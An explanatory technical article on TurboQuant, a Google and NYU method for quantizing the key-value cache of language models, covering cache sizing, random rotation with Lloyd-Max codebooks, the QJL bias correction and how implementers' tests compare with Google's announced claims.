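# TurboQuant, Google's algorithm for compressing the working memory of AI models

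## The key-value cache and what Google announced

TurboQuant is a method for storing long lists of numbers in fewer bits than usual. Researchers at Google and New York University published it in April 2025. It is best known for compressing the key-value cache (KV cache), the working memory that a language model builds up while it reads a prompt and writes an answer. Servers normally use 16 bits for each number in this cache, and TurboQuant reduces that to between 2.5 and 4. The method became famous in March 2026, when Google promised in a blog post that it would save a lot of memory with no loss of accuracy, and shares of memory-chip makers fell.

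### How a language model uses its cache

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a word, and writes one token at a time. Lockwood (2026), in *What are KV caches really?*, splits this process into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, which the user sees as a pause. During decode, the model predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, appends it to the text and repeats until it predicts that the answer is over.

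The mechanism that connects a new token to the earlier ones is attention. For each token, the model computes three vectors (a vector here is just a list of numbers): a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far by taking their inner product, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. These inner products are the attention scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of all the values under those weights. Zandieh, Daliri and Han (2024), in *QJL*, an earlier compression paper to which TurboQuant owes one of its parts, write the step in two formulas. With $a_i$ for the weight on token $i$, they come to this:

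$$o_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, v_i, \qquad (a_1,\dots,a_n) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\langle q_n,k_1\rangle,\dots,\langle q_n,k_n\rangle\big)$$

Here $q_n$ is the newest query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. (Most models also divide the scores by a constant first.) Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. Softmax raises the number e, about 2.72, to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If an error lowers the first score from 2 to 1, its weight drops to 0.73. Small errors in scores can therefore matter, and storing keys less precisely introduces such errors.

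A token's key and value never change once the model has computed them, because later tokens don't influence earlier ones. The model needs both again at every later step, so the server stores them in the KV cache. The cache doesn't hold queries because, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, the model computes a new query for the current token and doesn't need the old ones. Chatbots use a cache because without one, the user would wait through the prefill pause again before every word, and the pause would get longer as the answer did.

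### Why the cache grows

The other large item in a server's memory is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Their size is fixed, and all users share one copy. The cache, by contrast, gains an entry with every token, and each active conversation needs its own cache, except for any opening text it shares with other conversations. Doubling either the context length or the number of users doubles the cache.

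The exact size follows from the model's design:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 is there because each token has a key and a value. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer runs its own attention, with several sets of keys and values side by side, called key-value heads. The head dimension is the number of coordinates in one key or value vector.

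Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that Google used in some of its tests, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format, each number takes 2 bytes. *KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on storing caches for personal assistants, calculates that the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, for each token, which is about the size of a word. At the model's maximum context of 131,072 tokens, the cache reaches 16 GiB. A single user with a full-length document therefore needs more memory for the cache than for the model's weights, which the machine-learning site APXML puts at about 15 GiB. Sixteen users with 8,192 tokens each also need 16 GiB of cache.

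Meta had already reduced one factor in the formula, the number of key-value heads. Llama-3.1-8B computes 32 sets of queries per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each key-value head. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the smaller cache as one reason for this choice. With one key-value head per query head, each token would take up 512 KiB.

Other designers have since shrunk the cache much further. Raschka applied the same accounting to current models and found about 9.6 KiB per token for DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose cache merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Google's own Gemma 4 31B is at the other end of the range, with 850 KiB per token before the model discards old entries in the layers that use only recent tokens. How much a server gains from compressing the cache therefore depends heavily on which model it runs. The advantage of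 reducing the last factor, bytes per number, is that a company can do it to a model it already has, without changing or retraining it.

The cache takes up time as well as memory, because the chip has to fetch the stored keys and values for each new token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Attention over a BF16 cache needs only one operation per byte, or about eight when eight query heads share a key-value head, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. When the chip serves many users together, it can read the model's weights once for the whole batch, but it must still read each user's cache separately. By December 2026, *SealKV* (Balın, 2026) described the cache as the dominant cost of serving language models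 for long reasoning and for work as agents.

### Quantization and its hidden bits

Quantization replaces each precise number with the nearest value from a short list, so the computer only has to store a short code for that value. The *Review on TurboQuant* (2026), by Seoul National University's IDEA lab, gives an example in which the pair (−9.9, 5.6) becomes the 3-bit codes 100 and 010, which decode to (−10, 5). Three bits can distinguish eight values, and one list that fits the example runs from −10 to 7.5 in steps of 2.5. The pair takes 6 bits instead of the 32 it took in BF16.

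Rounding introduces an error of 0.1 in one coordinate and 0.6 in the other. The model uses the vector's inner product with a query, so the error there matters too. For the query (1, 2), the true score is −9.9 + 11.2 = 1.3, but the score after rounding is −10 + 10 = 0. Real caches do better than this example because the errors partly cancel across 128 coordinates, but the example shows why researchers track the error in inner products as well as in the vectors.

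The list also has to suit the size of the numbers, which varies a great deal within a cache. Suppose the next pair is (−0.099, 0.056). On a list with steps of 2.5, both numbers round to zero and the information is lost. Ordinary methods deal with this by dividing the data into small blocks and fitting a separate list to each. For every block they store at least two constants, a scale that gives the step size and a zero point that sets the list's position. These constants have to be precise, because an error in either would affect every number in the block.

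In the QJL paper, Zandieh and colleagues say the constants add about 1 or 2 bits per number, depending on the size of the block, and Google's blog post repeats the figure. Two 16-bit constants take up 32 bits, which adds 1 bit per number in a block of 32 numbers and 2 bits in a block of 16. A method advertised as using 2 bits per number would therefore use 3 or 4, and its compression would fall from eightfold to between fourfold and a bit over fivefold.

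Longer blocks reduce the overhead, to a quarter of a bit per number with 128 numbers in each block. But one very large number then stretches the grid for the other 127, and keys do contain such numbers. The QJL paper describes a few fixed coordinates in the deeper layers that are far larger than the rest. KIVI, a 2024 method used as a baseline in Google's tests, groups keys by coordinate across many tokens, so that a large coordinate gets its own grid. The figure of 1 to 2 bits is best read as the overhead of short blocks, which engineers can trade against accuracy.

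TurboQuant stores no constants for each block, but it does store some data besides the codes. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) states its guarantees for vectors of length one and suggests storing each vector's true length separately in floating point. For a vector of 128 coordinates, a 16-bit length adds only an eighth of a bit per number, but it should still be included in the total. *Read What Matters* (2026), a paper on a rival approach, argues that comparisons should count all such auxiliary data, for both TurboQuant and its competitors.

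### Compressing without a rehearsal

Engineers can also choose a better list of values through calibration. They run sample texts through the model, record the keys and values it produces, and fit the list to them. Calibration suits a model's weights, which are final before anyone uses the model, so it hardly matters if the fitting takes hours.

The server builds the cache while the user waits. Its contents depend on what the user types, so they can't be known in advance, and the server has to compress new keys and values in every layer throughout every conversation. This leaves no time to slowly fit a compression method to the data, which is why researchers are interested in what the TurboQuant paper calls online or data-oblivious methods, which work immediately on any vector. TurboQuant computes its list of values once, from theory, and uses the same list for every model whose vectors have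 the same number of coordinates.

Zandieh and colleagues slightly overstate the problem for the KV cache when they call methods that adapt to data unsuitable where the data keep changing. KVQuant, another method from 2024, calibrates in advance on sample text, and Singh lists it as reaching 3 bits with very little damage to the model's predictions. Calibration has two drawbacks: somebody has to repeat it for each new model, and the grid fits the sample texts, which may not resemble what users later write. Compression can also be delayed a little. KIVI leaves the most recent tokens uncompressed for a while, and SealKV waits until a block of tokens is complete before encoding it. The delay doesn't seem to hurt either method much.

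### From preprint to blog post

TurboQuant grew out of earlier work. The 2024 QJL paper showed how to keep a single bit per coordinate of a key and still estimate inner products correctly on average. *PolarQuant* (Han, Kacham and colleagues, February 2025) described how to avoid the block constants by rotating vectors at random and then storing angles. Amir Zandieh of Google Research co-wrote both papers and the TurboQuant paper.

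The TurboQuant paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 28 April 2025. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning, accepted it as a poster for its 2026 meeting. The paper's entry on OpenReview, where ICLR handles submissions, is dated 26 January 2026, according to Alex Knowledge Base's *TurboQuant*, a page of notes on the paper. Google's blog post followed on 24 March, and the conference took place in late April.

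So the method was eleven months old when most people first heard of it. The post introduced it with the words "Today, we introduce TurboQuant", and the press treated the method as new. Tom's Hardware, in *Google's TurboQuant reduces AI LLM cache memory capacity requirements*, reported that Google had published the algorithm that Tuesday.

Zandieh and Vahab Mirrokni, a vice president at Google, wrote the post and co-wrote the paper. Three of the post's claims spread around the world.

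The first concerns memory. Google ran its own tests of whether a model could find one small piece of information hidden in a very long text. In the blog post *TurboQuant*, Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) reported perfect results "while reducing the key value memory size by a factor of at least 6x". That reduction would shrink the 16 GiB cache in the Llama example above to less than 2.7 GiB.

Google claimed an "up to 8x performance increase" on H100 chips for TurboQuant at 4 bits per number, compared with uncompressed keys at 32 bits. It timed only the computation of attention logits, or attention scores, which are the inner products of queries with keys.

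Zandieh and Mirrokni wrote that TurboQuant achieves a large reduction in size "with zero accuracy loss". They said it can compress the cache to 3 bits per number without training, fine-tuning or any loss of accuracy.

The paper's claims are more restrained. Zandieh and colleagues report "absolute quality neutrality" at 3.5 bits per number and "marginal quality degradation" at 2.5 bits, and they say the method compresses the cache more than fivefold. The trade publication TechInformed noted at the time that the post and the paper made slightly different claims about quality. It also pointed out that Google had named its Gemini models as a place where the cache is a bottleneck but had published no plan for putting TurboQuant into a product.

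## How the first stage works: rotate the vector, then round each coordinate

The TurboQuant paper describes two algorithms. Zandieh and colleagues designed the simpler one to keep the mean squared error (MSE) low. It rotates each vector at random and then rounds each coordinate. This MSE version can be used on its own, but it is also the first stage of the second algorithm, which gives it one bit less per coordinate and uses the spare bit to correct inner products.

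### The steps

The setup runs once, before any user arrives. Engineers set the number of coordinates in a vector, $d$, and the number of bits per coordinate, $b$. The program then generates a random $d \times d$ rotation matrix, $\Pi$, and computes a codebook of $2^b$ allowed values, called centroids. To make the matrix, Zandieh and colleagues fill a grid with random numbers from a normal distribution and apply QR decomposition, a standard procedure that produces perpendicular columns of length one. Multiplying a vector by this matrix rotates the vector without changing its length.

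The server then compresses each new vector $x$ in three steps:

1. It computes the vector's length, stores it as a separate number, and divides $x$ by it.
2. It multiplies the result by $\Pi$, which gives the rotated vector $y$.
3. For each coordinate of $y$, it finds the nearest centroid and stores that centroid's position in the codebook, which takes $b$ bits.

To recover the vector, the server looks up the centroids, multiplies by the transposed matrix $\Pi^\top$, which undoes the rotation, and multiplies by the stored length. In symbols, with $c_k$ for the centroids:

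$$y = \Pi\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{idx}_j = \arg\min_k |y_j - c_k|, \qquad \tilde y_j = c_{\mathrm{idx}_j}, \qquad \tilde x = \lVert x\rVert\,\Pi^\top \tilde y$$

Undoing the rotation doesn't make the rounding error any larger or smaller, because rotations preserve lengths.

Every vector gets the same rotation, which saves a lot of work. An inner product stays the same if both vectors turn together, so

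$$\langle q, \Pi^\top \tilde y\rangle = \langle \Pi q, \tilde y\rangle$$

The server can rotate the newest query once and compare it with thousands of keys in their rotated form, instead of rotating every key back. It can also add up the weighted value vectors in rotated form and rotate only the sum back. Many models mark a token's position by turning its query and key through angles that depend on the position, a technique called RoPE, so the order of the two steps matters. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026), which uses a similar rotation in a hardware design, applies it after RoPE because the opposite order would require an inverse rotation for every key read.

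### Why rotation helps

A fixed codebook works badly on raw keys because the relative sizes of the coordinates vary so much from key to key. One key may have 128 coordinates of similar size, while another has nearly all its length in two or three of them. Dividing each key by its length doesn't remove this difference.

A random rotation does. It is equally likely to turn a vector in any direction, so whatever the input was, the rotated vector is a random point on the sphere of radius one. The coordinates of such a point follow a known distribution, a rescaled Beta distribution with this density:

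$$f(t) = C_d\,\big(1-t^2\big)^{\frac{d-3}{2}}, \qquad -1 \le t \le 1$$

The constant $C_d$ depends only on the number of coordinates and makes the total probability equal one. The last factor determines the shape of the distribution. With $d = 3$ the exponent is zero, so every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. As $d$ grows, the probability concentrates around zero because the squares of the coordinates must add up to one. With 128 coordinates, the average square is 1/128.

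In high dimensions, the curve is close to a normal distribution with variance $1/d$. For $d = 128$, the last factor is $(1-t^2)^{62.5}$, which is approximately $e^{-62.5t^2}$ when $t$ is small. The matching factor in the normal curve is $e^{-64t^2}$. *OrbitQuant* (2026), which applies the same stage to image and video generators, treats the normal approximation as accurate in 64 or more dimensions.

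The coordinates are also nearly independent. They can't be fully independent, since one very large coordinate leaves less length for the rest, but with 128 coordinates this hardly matters. The server can therefore round each coordinate separately without losing much. And because the distribution is known in advance, the server doesn't have to store the scale or zero point that ordinary methods store for each block.

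The Beta distribution describes the values a rotated coordinate takes over many random draws of the rotation, whatever the input, but a server draws the rotation only once. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) lists this as a limitation. For example, if many keys have a large component in common, a given rotated coordinate will have a similar value in all of them instead of varying along the bell curve.

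*UltraQuant* (2026), an optimized 4-bit implementation, found that real keys only approximately follow the Beta distribution after rotation, so the theoretical centroids are slightly off their best positions. It therefore refit the table of 16 centroids to captured keys. The rotation mattered much more than this adjustment. Without it, even centroids tuned to the model left about 2.3 times the squared error.

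### Choosing the centroids

The codebook should minimize the average squared distance from a coordinate to its nearest centroid. This is k-means clustering, a standard way of grouping data around central points, applied to a known one-dimensional probability distribution instead of a set of data points. The Lloyd-Max algorithm solves this problem by repeatedly placing a boundary halfway between each pair of neighbouring centroids, then moving each centroid to the average of the distribution between its two boundaries.

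With 2 bits, each coordinate can be rounded to one of four centroids. For a normal distribution with variance 1, a reasonable first guess is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. The distribution's average is 0.460 between 0 and 1, and 1.525 above 1, so the centroids move to ±0.460 and ±1.525. That shifts the outer boundaries to about ±0.99, which changes the averages again. After more rounds, the centroids settle at ±0.453 and ±1.51, the values in the TurboQuant paper. The two inner centroids are closer to each other than to the outer ones because most coordinates are near zero.

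These numbers are older than TurboQuant. Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, point out that the 2022 quantization method EDEN uses the same centroids after the same kind of rotation. For 3 bits, *PolyKV* (2026), a paper on sharing one compressed cache among several agents, gives the eight values ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152. To use any of these codebooks on vectors of length one, the program divides the values by $\sqrt{d}$.

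### An example with 128 coordinates and 2 bits

Suppose a 128-coordinate key is (10, 0, 0, …, 0). The server stores the key's length, 10, and divides the key by it to get (1, 0, 0, …, 0).

Since $1/\sqrt{128}$ is about 0.088, the four centroids are ±0.040 and ±0.133. Rounding the vector without rotating it would turn the 1 into 0.133 and every zero into 0.040 or −0.040. The total squared error would be about 0.95, nearly as large as the vector's squared length of 1.

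Rotation replaces the vector with the first column of $\Pi$, which is 128 numbers with a typical size of 0.088. About two thirds of them lie between −0.088 and 0.088, and even the largest is usually only about 0.25. The boundaries between centroids are at −0.087, 0 and 0.087, so the four codes work like this:

| Rotated coordinate | Code | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.087 | 00 | −0.133 |
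| −0.087 to 0 | 01 | −0.040 |
| 0 to 0.087 | 10 | 0.040 |
| above 0.087 | 11 | 0.133 |

A coordinate of 0.10 gets the 2-bit code 11 and is decoded as 0.133, an error of 0.033. With 3 bits, the nearest centroid would be 0.119 and the error 0.019.

At 2 bits per coordinate, the expected squared error over all 128 coordinates is 11.7% of the vector's squared length, according to Zandieh and colleagues. The rotation turns one very large error into many small ones. When the server rotates the vector back, the first coordinate comes out at about 8.8 instead of 10, and the other 127, which should be zero, are typically off by about 0.3 in either direction.

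The decoded vector is also about 6% too short, because Lloyd-Max replaces numbers with the averages of their groups, which removes some of their spread. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, has an option that stretches the decoded vector back to the right length. According to its documentation, this option improves perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 0.8% at 4 bits.

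The codes take up 128 × 2 = 256 bits. Storing the length in 16 bits brings the total to 272 bits, or 34 bytes, compared with 256 bytes in BF16. That is 2.125 bits per coordinate and a compression of 7.5 times, rather than the 8 times that the codes alone would give. The codebook and the rotation also take up memory, but the server needs only one copy of each for millions of vectors.

The codes could in principle be compressed a little further, because some are more common than others. In the example, each inner centroid gets about 34% of the coordinates and each outer one about 16%. Using shorter codes for the more common centroids would save space, as Morse code does with common letters. Zandieh and colleagues calculate that this would reduce the size by about 5% at 4 bits, where it helps most, but they left it out to keep the method simple and fast.

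### The rotation that software actually uses

Multiplying a vector by a full 128 × 128 matrix takes 16,384 multiplications, and the server would have to do this for every new key and value in every layer. Most implementations use a randomized Hadamard transform instead. It first flips the signs of randomly selected coordinates, using the same selection for every vector. Then it replaces each pair of coordinates $(a, b)$ with $(a+b,\ a-b)$. A second round does the same with numbers from different pairs, so each result mixes four of the original coordinates. After seven rounds, every number mixes all 128. Dividing by $\sqrt{128}$ restores the vector's original length. The seven rounds take 7 × 128 = 896 additions and subtractions.

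The shortcut preserves lengths and inner products, as a rotation does (strictly, it may also mirror the vector). But it has far fewer possible outcomes than a fully random rotation, and for some vectors the resulting coordinates don't follow a bell curve. *DASHQuant* (Feng, Indyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the vector from the example above as a case where the shortcut fails. The vector's only non-zero coordinate has nothing to mix with, so all 128 resulting coordinates have the same size, 0.088. Each is just above the boundary at 0.087 and decodes to 0.133. The key (10, 0, …, 0) therefore comes back as roughly (15, 0, …, 0), with a squared error of 0.26 of the squared length instead of 0.117. Its direction is still correct, so vLLM's length correction would completely repair this particular case.

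Researchers have proposed two remedies. Feng and colleagues shift the boundaries between centroids by a random amount. They prove that a single transform then matches the error bound for full rotations as the number of bits grows, but this doesn't settle what happens at 2 or 3 bits. Ben-Basat, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing With Randomized Hadamard Transforms*, apply the transform twice with fresh random signs. They prove that the probability of a coordinate falling below any given value then differs from the normal distribution's by at most $1.28/\sqrt{d}$. With 128 coordinates that allows a gap of 11 percentage points, so the guarantee is loose for vectors as short as keys. They note that real inputs are rarely the worst case and propose a quick test of each vector to decide whether one transform is enough. Keys have a few large coordinates rather than just one, so a single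 transform probably mixes them reasonably well.

Software labeled TurboQuant may also apply the method to only part of the cache. vLLM rotates keys and rounds them to Lloyd-Max centroids, but it rounds values to an evenly spaced grid and stores a scale and a zero point for each value vector. TurboQuant was meant to eliminate these constants, though they take up little space when 128 numbers share them. The chip maker AMD's version also uses the rotation and the codebook only for keys.

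### How a method gets 2.5 bits

A codebook with 2 bits has four centroids and one with 3 bits has eight, so a bit-width of 2.5 has to be an average. In their tests on language models, Zandieh and colleagues split the coordinates, which they call channels, into outliers with unusually large values and all the others. They run TurboQuant separately on each group and give the outliers more bits.

The rotation spreads out the outliers, but it also spreads their errors, so it helps to treat them separately. In the example, a single coordinate of 10 led to errors of about 0.3 in 127 coordinates that had none before. If some of those coordinates had held small but useful numbers, the errors would have obscured them. Compressing the outliers as a separate group keeps their errors out of the other coordinates. Suppose that 32 outlier channels hold 90% of a key's squared length. Compressing all the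 channels together at 2 bits gives an error of 0.117. Compressing the two groups separately, with 3 bits for the outliers and 2 for the rest, reduces the error to about 0.04.

The paper calculates the average for its 2.5-bit setting from 32 outlier channels at 3 bits and 96 regular channels at 2 bits, as (32 × 3 + 96 × 2)/128 = 2.5, but that expression equals 2.25. The average would be 2.5 if the outliers had 4 bits each, or if the total included a 16-bit length for each of the two groups, which adds a quarter of a bit per coordinate. The paper gives neither explanation, and for the 3.5-bit setting it mentions only "a different ratio" of outliers to regular channels, so anyone who wants to reproduce the results has to guess what these settings were.

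Splitting the channels also makes the method more complicated. Someone has to identify the outlier channels, which depend on the model, whereas the basic algorithm needs no information about the data. The fast Hadamard transform, in its usual form, also requires a length that is a power of two, so it works for the group of 32 channels but not the group of 96.

### Why this stage isn't PolarQuant

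The algorithm in the TurboQuant paper rounds ordinary coordinates, but a reader of Google's blog post could easily conclude, wrongly, that it stores angles. In the post, Zandieh and Mirrokni call the first stage "the PolarQuant method" and explain PolarQuant as a switch to polar coordinates, in which "3 blocks East, 4 blocks North" becomes a distance of 5 blocks and an angle. Their summary of the first stage, however, fits the paper's algorithm: a random rotation followed by a standard quantizer for each part of the vector.

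The real PolarQuant, by Han and colleagues, also begins with a random rotation, but it then takes the coordinates in pairs and turns each pair into a radius and an angle. Next, it pairs up the radii and repeats the conversion. For example, the coordinates (3, 4, 5, 12) first become the radii 5 and 13, with angles of 53 and 67 degrees. The pair (5, 13) then becomes a radius of 13.9 and an angle of 69 degrees. The method has replaced four coordinates with one radius and three angles, and it can recover the originals from them.

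After the rotation, these angles, like TurboQuant's coordinates, follow known distributions. The angles from the first round are spread evenly around the circle. Later ones lie between 0 and 90 degrees, since radii can't be negative, and cluster more tightly around 45 degrees with each round. PolarQuant can therefore round the angles with codebooks computed in advance.

Han and colleagues stop after four rounds, which leaves one radius and 15 angles for every 16 coordinates. They use 4 bits for each of the eight angles from the first round, 2 bits for each of the other seven, and 16 bits for the radius. The total is 32 + 14 + 16 = 62 bits, or 3.875 bits per coordinate. The radius accounts for 1 bit per coordinate, which is about as much overhead as the block constants that PolarQuant was meant to avoid. TurboQuant stores only one length for all 128 coordinates. Zandieh and colleagues evidently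 regard TurboQuant and PolarQuant as different methods, since their tests compare the two.

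## The one-bit correction, and whether it is worth its bit

The first stage leaves decoded vectors slightly too short, so inner products computed from them are too small on average. TurboQuant's second algorithm removes this error with one bit per coordinate, leaving the first stage with one bit fewer. Several of the main implementations omit the correction, because the lost bit and the added noise seem to do more harm than the error.

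### Why rounding shrinks inner products

The effect is largest at 1 bit. The codebook then has only two centroids, ±0.798/√d, so a rotated vector of 128 coordinates decodes to 128 numbers, each either 0.071 or −0.071. After the server rotates it back, the decoded vector is about 0.64 times the original plus an error at right angles to it. This error is equally likely to point in any perpendicular direction, so its effect on an inner product averages out to zero over many random rotations, but the factor of 0.64 remains. Zandieh and colleagues show that this factor is 2/π when vectors have many coordinates. A true inner product of 0.5 therefore comes out near 0.32 on average.

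More bits reduce this bias. If $D$ is the expected squared error for a vector of length one, the average estimate is $1-D$ times the true inner product, because each Lloyd-Max centroid is the average of the numbers it replaces. Zandieh and colleagues put $D$ at about 0.36, 0.117, 0.03 and 0.009 for 1 to 4 bits. For a true inner product of 0.5, the average estimate is therefore 0.44 at 2 bits, about 0.48 at 3 bits and just under 0.50 at 4 bits. The same factor shrank the first coordinate of the key in the earlier example from 10 to 8.8.

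### How the correction works

To compress a vector $x$ of length one to $b$ bits per coordinate, the server takes four steps:

1. It compresses $x$ with the first stage, using $b-1$ bits, and decodes the result to get $\tilde x$.
2. It computes the leftover error, or residual, $r = x - \tilde x$.
3. It multiplies $r$ by a second random matrix, $G$, and keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the result: $z = \mathrm{sign}(Gr)$. The entries of $G$ are independent draws from a normal distribution.
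4. It stores the codes from the first stage, the signs and the length of the residual.

The third step is QJL, the method from the 2024 paper. When a query $q$ arrives, the server estimates its inner product with $x$ as

$$\langle q,\tilde x\rangle \;+\; \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{\sqrt{\pi/2}}{d}\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\langle g_i,q\rangle\,z_i$$

where $g_i$ is row $i$ of $G$. The first term is the ordinary estimate and the second is the correction.

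To see why the total is unbiased, split the query into a part along $r$ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part's product with $g_i$ is unrelated to the sign $z_i$, so it contributes zero on average. The part along $r$ has length $\langle q,r\rangle/\lVert r\rVert$ (with a minus sign if it points the other way). Multiplying by $z_i$ turns its contribution into that length times the absolute value of a standard normal number, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. So

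$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle g_i,q\rangle\,z_i\big] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\langle q,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

The constants in the estimator cancel $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $\lVert r\rVert$, which leaves $\langle q,r\rangle$. Since $x=\tilde x+r$, adding the first term gives exactly $\langle q,x\rangle$.

A 128-coordinate key at 3 bits needs 256 bits for the first-stage codes and 128 for the signs. If the key's length and the residual's length take 16 bits each, the total is 416 bits, or 3.25 bits per coordinate. The server must also multiply every new key's residual by $G$. *OScaR* (2026), a paper on a rival compression method, estimates that dropping QJL and searching the codebook more efficiently would together cut the work of compressing a 10,000-token prompt by about a third.

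"Unbiased" means that the errors average to zero over all the matrices the server might have drawn. But the server draws $G$ once and stores each key's signs once, so the error for a given query and key is fixed. *HyperQuant* (2026) makes this point about a related method that rotates and rounds vectors. Different keys still have different errors, which can partly cancel when many tokens share the attention. When one token gets most of the attention, its error matters even if the method is accurate on average.

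A single random draw can matter a great deal in the first stage too. In *AXELRAM*, Nishida (2026) tested ten random sign patterns for the Hadamard transform, without QJL. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose by at most 0.02. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, started at 8.3 and rose by 9.6 on average and by 51 with the worst pattern.

### Less bias, more noise

The correction increases the noise in two ways. Taking a bit from the first stage makes the residual larger, and QJL then estimates the residual's contribution imprecisely, from signs alone. In *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*, Paolo D'Alberto of AMD calculates that removing one bit roughly quadruples the squared error and that QJL multiplies the resulting variance by π/2. Together, these make the variance of the inner product 2π, or about 6.3,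 times as high. The TurboQuant paper's own figures for 2 to 4 bits imply a factor of about 5 to 6.

This comparison ignores the bias that the correction removes, so the next table includes it. The table applies the formulas to a key and a query that each have 128 coordinates and length one, and whose true inner product is 0.5. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise. The last column uses the TurboQuant paper's upper bounds.

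| Bits per coordinate | Average estimate, MSE version | Typical error, MSE version | Typical error, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The correction clearly helps at 1 bit, makes little difference at 2 bits and about doubles the error at 3 and 4 bits. It does worse when the true inner product is smaller, because the bias it removes shrinks in proportion while the noise stays the same. At 2 bits, when the true inner product is 0.1, the typical error is 0.03 without the correction and up to 0.07 with it.

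Zandieh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 100,000 compressed text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text, with 1,000 queries. The corrected version estimated inner products better at low bit-widths, but the MSE version overtook it as the number of bits increased. Their embeddings had 1,536 coordinates, twelve times as many as a typical key. QJL's noise falls when vectors have more coordinates, while the MSE version's bias hardly changes, so the correction should lose its advantage at fewer bits for keys than it did in this test.

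The paper justifies the correction mainly by the needs of vector search, where it calls unbiased estimates essential. It doesn't say whether its KV cache tests used the version with the correction, so Google's good results on language models can't show whether the correction helped.

### What the exponential does to noise

Unbiased scores would be more useful if attention used them directly, but softmax first raises e to the power of each score. In the earlier two-token example, scores of 2 and 0 gave the first token a weight of 0.88. Suppose noise moves the first score to 3 or 1 with equal probability. The score still averages 2, but the weight is now 0.95 or 0.73, which averages 0.84.

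This happens because the exponential curve bends upward, so an upward error adds more than an equal downward error removes. For normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average exponential is too large by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or 1.65 when $\sigma$ is 1. This factor largely cancels when softmax divides by the total if every score is equally noisy and attention is spread over many tokens, but not if one relevant token competes with thousands of irrelevant ones. In that case, the combined weight of the irrelevant tokens almost certainly goes up, while the relevant token gets a single error that is equally likely to raise or lower its score.

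*Quantized Keys Steal Attention* (2026) describes this problem in video generators that compress the keys of earlier frames but not those of the frames they are working on. Noise in the scores draws attention towards the compressed keys. The paper subtracts half the noise variance from each compressed key's score, which recovers much of the lost video quality without an extra bit per coordinate.

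The MSE version's bias does less damage at 3 or 4 bits. It multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor, which spreads attention slightly more evenly. At 3 bits, a score of 2 becomes about 1.94 on average, and the first token's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.87.

The model averages values without putting them through an exponential, so each decoded value should be as close to the original as possible. The correction makes values less accurate, because adding the decoded signs multiplies the first stage's squared error by about 1.57. With a total of 2 bits, the first stage gets 1 bit and has an error of 0.36, which the correction raises to about 0.57. Using both bits for the first stage gives an error of 0.117.

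D'Alberto nevertheless argues that QJL belongs on values, because unbiased errors cancel when the model averages many values. This argument is weak, since averaging also reduces the MSE version's random errors, which are smaller to begin with. The MSE version's average still comes out slightly too small, but a constant factor could fix that. D'Alberto also presents using QJL on values as TurboQuant's own design, although the TurboQuant paper doesn't assign the correction to either keys or values. An early plugin for vLLM, described on PyPI, the public index of Python software, applied QJL only to keys.

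### What happened when implementers dropped it

The most informative test comes from AMD, whose engineers ran Llama 3.1 8B with 4 bits for both keys and values. The MSE version scored 73.6% and beat every version with QJL on the keys. The engineers tried QJL with three kinds of random matrix, and the worst was the one the TurboQuant paper specifies, a plain matrix of normally distributed numbers. Making its rows perpendicular, or replacing it with a Hadamard transform, brought the score to within 4 percentage points of the MSE version. A poor result with QJL can therefore be partly due to the choice of matrix. When the engineers applied QJL to values at 2 bits, accuracy fell to between 31% and 41%, as expected from the larger error in the decoded values.

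*OScaR* reports much larger losses at 2.5 bits. It tested two models that read images on OCRBench, a set of 1,000 questions about text in pictures, using a community implementation called TurboQuant+:

| Model | Uncompressed | Without QJL | With QJL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 536 | 501 | 403 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 858 | 847 | 626 |

The damage was worst on questions about documents. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 169 of 200 correctly without QJL and 57 with it. The particular code might account for part of such a large gap, especially given what AMD found about matrices. But users who download community code would face the same loss.

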